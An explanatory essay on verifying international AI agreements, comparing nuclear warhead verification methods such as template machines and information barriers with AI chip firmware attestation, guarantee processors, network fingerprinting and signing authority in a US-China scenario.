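The Trilateral Initiative brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002. Under it, Russian scientists began building an attribute machine called AVNG with help from two American laboratories, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. The machine tests whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material. The laboratories hadn't finished it when the initiative ended, but they demonstrated it to a Russian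 and American audience in Sarov, Russia, in June 2009, using plutonium samples of several kilograms.

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a machine that checked six attributes of plutonium. MacArthur (2014) notes in *Warhead Confirmation* that the scientists used it on a component of an American weapon, and calls this the only measurement of its kind. China's nuclear weapons laboratory completed a similar six-attribute machine in 2011.

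The best-known template machine is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed between 1999 and 2001. It sorts an object's gamma rays into 16 energy bins and compares the 16 counts with those of a reference item. In tests at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, it reliably identified various types of weapons and components.

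TRIS stores its template electronically and signs it as a whole, so inspectors can't see any part of it. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed using a punched card instead:

1. The host country measures a warhead in private and punches 12 counts into a card. It adds random padding so that nobody can work out the counts from the card's hash.
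2. The inspectors choose a reference warhead, perhaps directly from a missile. The machine reads the card, displays its hash, and tests whether the warhead matches the card.
3. If it does, both sides accept the card and the inspectors write down the hash.
4. At each later inspection, the machine displays the hash again, which shows that the host hasn't swapped the card. It then passes or fails the object.

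The method was tested on a 4.5 kg plutonium ball, which passed all 100 repeated measurements. The card's hash works much like a build tag, because it lets inspectors count the warheads that match a card without learning the numbers on it.

### Why believe the green light?

The inspectors have to be sure that the machine has no hidden trapdoor that makes it accept a fake warhead, and the host has to be sure that no hidden channel leaks the real warhead's design. Yan and Glaser call these concerns serious obstacles to using such machines. MacArthur asks why inspectors should believe the machine's lights when the object, the measuring system and the data are all hidden from them.

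Rival states can design the measuring machine jointly. Another safeguard is to build several copies and let the inspectors choose one at random to take apart in private, while another copy does the measuring. American scientists built a machine from ordinary commercial parts, which they bought without revealing the purpose, so that suppliers would have little chance to tamper with them. Whichever side handles the machine last could still alter it after the other has checked it.

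In 2020, Glaser and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier, meaning that inspectors had never been able to confirm that one worked as claimed. They knew of one case in which Russian visitors watched an American barrier measure a classified object, but the visitors could not check the barrier itself. The prototype built by Glaser's team uses a 1970s processor, the 6502, because simpler hardware should be easier to examine.

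The laboratories had developed attribute checks partly for Mayak, a Russian site for storing plutonium from weapons. But Russia decided to store only plutonium that it had first converted into unclassified forms. This left no secret to protect, so nobody used the checks there. But according to Yan and Glaser, inspectors could then no longer verify that the plutonium had come from warheads.

### Applying the warhead checks to firmware

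The two kinds of warhead check correspond closely to the two ways of reporting firmware:

| Warheads | Firmware |
|---|---|
| attribute, such as "more than 2 kg of plutonium" | property, such as "debug access is off" |
| template taken from a reference warhead | exact measurement of a build that both states have examined |
| information barrier with a green or red light | verifier that compares measurements in secret and reports only a pass or fail |

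Kane and colleagues' objection to attributes also applies to properties. Two rival states might agree on the property "the chip slows down without a licence", but a build with this property could still accept licences signed with a second, secret key. Comparing the build exactly with one that both states had examined would rule out any version with such a key added.

Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates are best for many items of the same type, and an AI data centre fits that description well. The two states could examine build C together, agree that it obeys the treaty, and put its measurement in a sealed device. The device would receive each chip's signed report and show only whether it matched that measurement.

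Firmware is harder to control than a warhead because it can change much faster. An operator can replace a chip's firmware remotely in minutes, while a warhead in a sealed container stays the same. New types of warhead take years to develop, but whoever holds the signing key for a chip's firmware can release a new build in an afternoon. If the chipmaker released one every month, the two states would have to examine twelve builds a year.

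A trustworthy reference is also harder to find for firmware than for warheads. Inspectors have some reason to trust a warhead taken from a missile, because its owner needs it to work. A firmware build taken from a busy data centre is certainly in use, but it may not comply with the treaty, so someone has to examine the code.

### When a rival designed the chip

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from July 2025, consider an inspecting state that distrusts the chip's designer as well as its operator. They identify several problems:

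- The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, and could abuse it. They suggest revoking the designer's key, and note that the authority to approve firmware might pass to the inspecting side.
- The hardware may contain a backdoor. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the claimed design. They would also have to check that the design itself has no backdoor.
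- The designer could supply false reference values, so that a treaty-breaking build passed every check.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the reference values jointly by emulating a compliant start-up on hardware that keeps each side's information private. The operator's state could load its confidential code, and the inspecting state could confirm that the emulator was running the firmware both had agreed on. The emulator would run the start-up sequence and calculate the hashes a compliant chip should report. Neither side would have to rely on the designer's numbers or see the other's code. Baker and colleagues sketch this idea only briefly and don't report a test of it.

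The difficulty is finding an emulator that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that privacy-preserving technology is secure only if the inspecting state has other reasons to trust the hardware underneath. If the emulator ran on NVIDIA chips, China would have to trust American hardware to check other American hardware. But the two states would need only one such machine, and it could be slow, because it would run once for each build. They could examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine 10,000 chips in a data centre.

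A correct reference value doesn't help if the chip misreports its own measurements. Firmware takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might report the hash of a clean build. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may need to scan the memory that holds the first stage of the firmware.

Rival states may not trust each other's cryptographic standards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes combining hashes from the SHA family, a US standard, with hashes from Russia's GOST family, partly for political reasons. A US-China treaty could similarly pair SHA with China's standard, SM3.

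To detect firmware swaps between inspections, Baker and colleagues suggest random checks, electricity meters, or a hardware counter that increases whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If inspectors read the same number in March and June, they would know the chip hadn't run unsigned firmware in between, without learning which versions it had run. The counter wouldn't detect a treaty-breaking build that carried a valid signature, so it would still matter who controls the signing key.

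### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't want a treaty to depend on chips alone. They propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips, including firmware attestation
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters, combined with rerunning some of the declared work
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
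- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence agencies

They consider the layers largely independent, and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. This makes firmware less important. For example, if each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If the chips' reports were worthless, the other five would miss it 3.1% of the time.

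A treaty signed soon would have much less protection. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The three layers that rely on people would miss a violation 12.5% of the time under the same assumptions, and probably more often in practice, because a small, loyal team could defeat all of them at once. Adding reliable chip reports to these three would halve that rate to about 6%.

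### Checks that don't depend on firmware

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States and China could also rely on physical access while the technology matures. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limits on the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for sending text answers to users but not for exchanging the updates needed in a large training run. Inspectors would need to monitor the hardware but wouldn't need access to the operator's code. They would have little use for firmware versions if the hardware itself enforced the limit.

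They are less optimistic about checking an operator's declared work by rerunning it. This would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to reduce the need for shared trust. Devices on every connection between a data centre and the outside world hash the data going in and out. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

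The design deals with much of the trapdoor problem. The operator uses a passive optical splitter, which copies a light signal without processing it, to confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. Each side can therefore check components it doesn't trust, so no processor has to be trusted by both. Cankaya and colleagues specify the device but haven't built it. It would make it harder to send the results of a secret training run out over the network, but wouldn't directly prevent the run. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for hidden connections.

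Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They drew largely on one of these for the regime they consider sufficient for declared chips, which would put all the chips in monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which would make their firmware version irrelevant, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

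Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, and neither exact firmware versions nor properties help with them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A secret data centre the size of the example fleet would be near the limit of what satellites can detect.

### Publishing the firmware instead of hiding the version

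Petrie and colleagues propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip and sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing power. It would be fully open source so that every state could inspect it.

A chipmaker would have less reason to object to publishing the guarantee processor's design than to publishing its own firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the guarantee processor can be small and simple, and that publishing its design wouldn't reveal the AI chip's trade secrets. In their most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a buffer that the guarantee processor can access, so inspectors don't have to trust the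 AI chip's internal operation.

Openness removes much of the reason to hide versions, because the guarantee processor's firmware would contain no business secrets if anyone could read it. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update regularly, such as every three months. If every chip had to run the latest build, a list of versions would reveal little about the operator and wouldn't help an attacker choose targets. But a flaw in that build would affect every chip at once.

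Secrecy about the safeguards would be weak protection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue for publishing even the procedures for overseeing chip production. The main attackers would be the treaty's own members, who would presumably already know the procedures, so publishing them would mostly help independent experts look for weaknesses.

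Open code can still have serious flaws. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for security bugs in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, three open-source projects for the security components that check a system's firmware. The maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown bugs. Aarne and Petrie had named Caliptra and OpenTitan as promising examples for a guarantee processor. Because the code is public, a hostile intelligence service could run the same kind of search and keep the results secret.

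States would also need to know that the chips they receive match the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but if they had tampered with only ten, the chance would be 1%. Those odds may be acceptable for enforcing a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but not for preventing model theft, where one compromised device may be enough.

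The technology isn't ready for a treaty yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature, and cites an estimate that hardware controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari also argues that states should aim to make tampering detectable, as the IAEA does in its nuclear inspections, rather than demand perfectly tamper-proof hardware.

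If guarantee processors become available, both states should see the exact build that each processor runs. The AI chip's own firmware could then stay secret, because the treaty wouldn't depend on it.

### American chips in a Chinese data centre

Until then, a treaty that lets both sides report only properties could favour the state that designs the chips. Suppose the example data centre is in China and an American company designed its 10,000 chips. China reports to the United States only that all of them pass.

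If the chips use a verification system like NVIDIA's, the US government could order the chipmaker to hand over its records of requests for reference files and learn that 1,450 chips run build C. If its intelligence agencies knew of an unpublished flaw in that build, they would have a list of targets. China would have no comparable source when it inspected an American data centre with the same chips:

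| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Versions on the chips in China | possibly, through the chipmaker | yes, from the operator |
| Versions on the chips in the United States | yes, from the operator or chipmaker | no, only a pass |
| Source code of the firmware | could obtain it from the chipmaker | no |
| Power to have new builds signed | through the chipmaker | no |

China could stop the leak fairly easily. The operator could download the chipmaker's whole catalogue of reference files every week, rather than requesting one file at a time, and check its chips against the local copy. The chipmaker would also have to provide a full list of revoked certificates, since a query about a single certificate can identify the chip it belongs to.

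The power to sign builds is a harder problem. The United States could have the chipmaker sign a build that ignores the treaty's limit and issue a matching reference value. American chips running that build would pass every firmware check. Telling China the exact version wouldn't solve this, because China still wouldn't know what the code does.

China would need to examine each build with the United States and have a say in its approval. Baker and colleagues' idea of moving signing authority to the inspecting side goes too far here, because the United States wouldn't let China alone decide what American chips can run. Requiring a signature from each state would be more balanced. Petrie and Aarne's design allows this, since the guarantee processor can refuse any update that the specified parties haven't approved. Existing chips generally need only the manufacturer's signature.

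Requiring both states to sign each firmware update would let either one block an urgent security fix. The treaty could require the operator to switch off the affected chips until the two sides agreed. China might reasonably fear that the United States would create such disputes on purpose, so the rule should apply equally to chips in both countries.

A chip designed by a rival could also contain a hidden off switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the secure enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would want them to be hard to open. They advise against letting a rival build the guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Instead, they suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. This would prevent either side from secretly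 approving a forbidden training run, but a faulty or malicious processor could still shut the chip down.

China therefore shouldn't accept property certificates alone for American-designed chips in the United States unless it has a say in which builds the chipmaker can sign, or can rely on checks that don't depend on firmware, such as inspections and network taps. The same applies to the United States for Chinese-designed chips in China.
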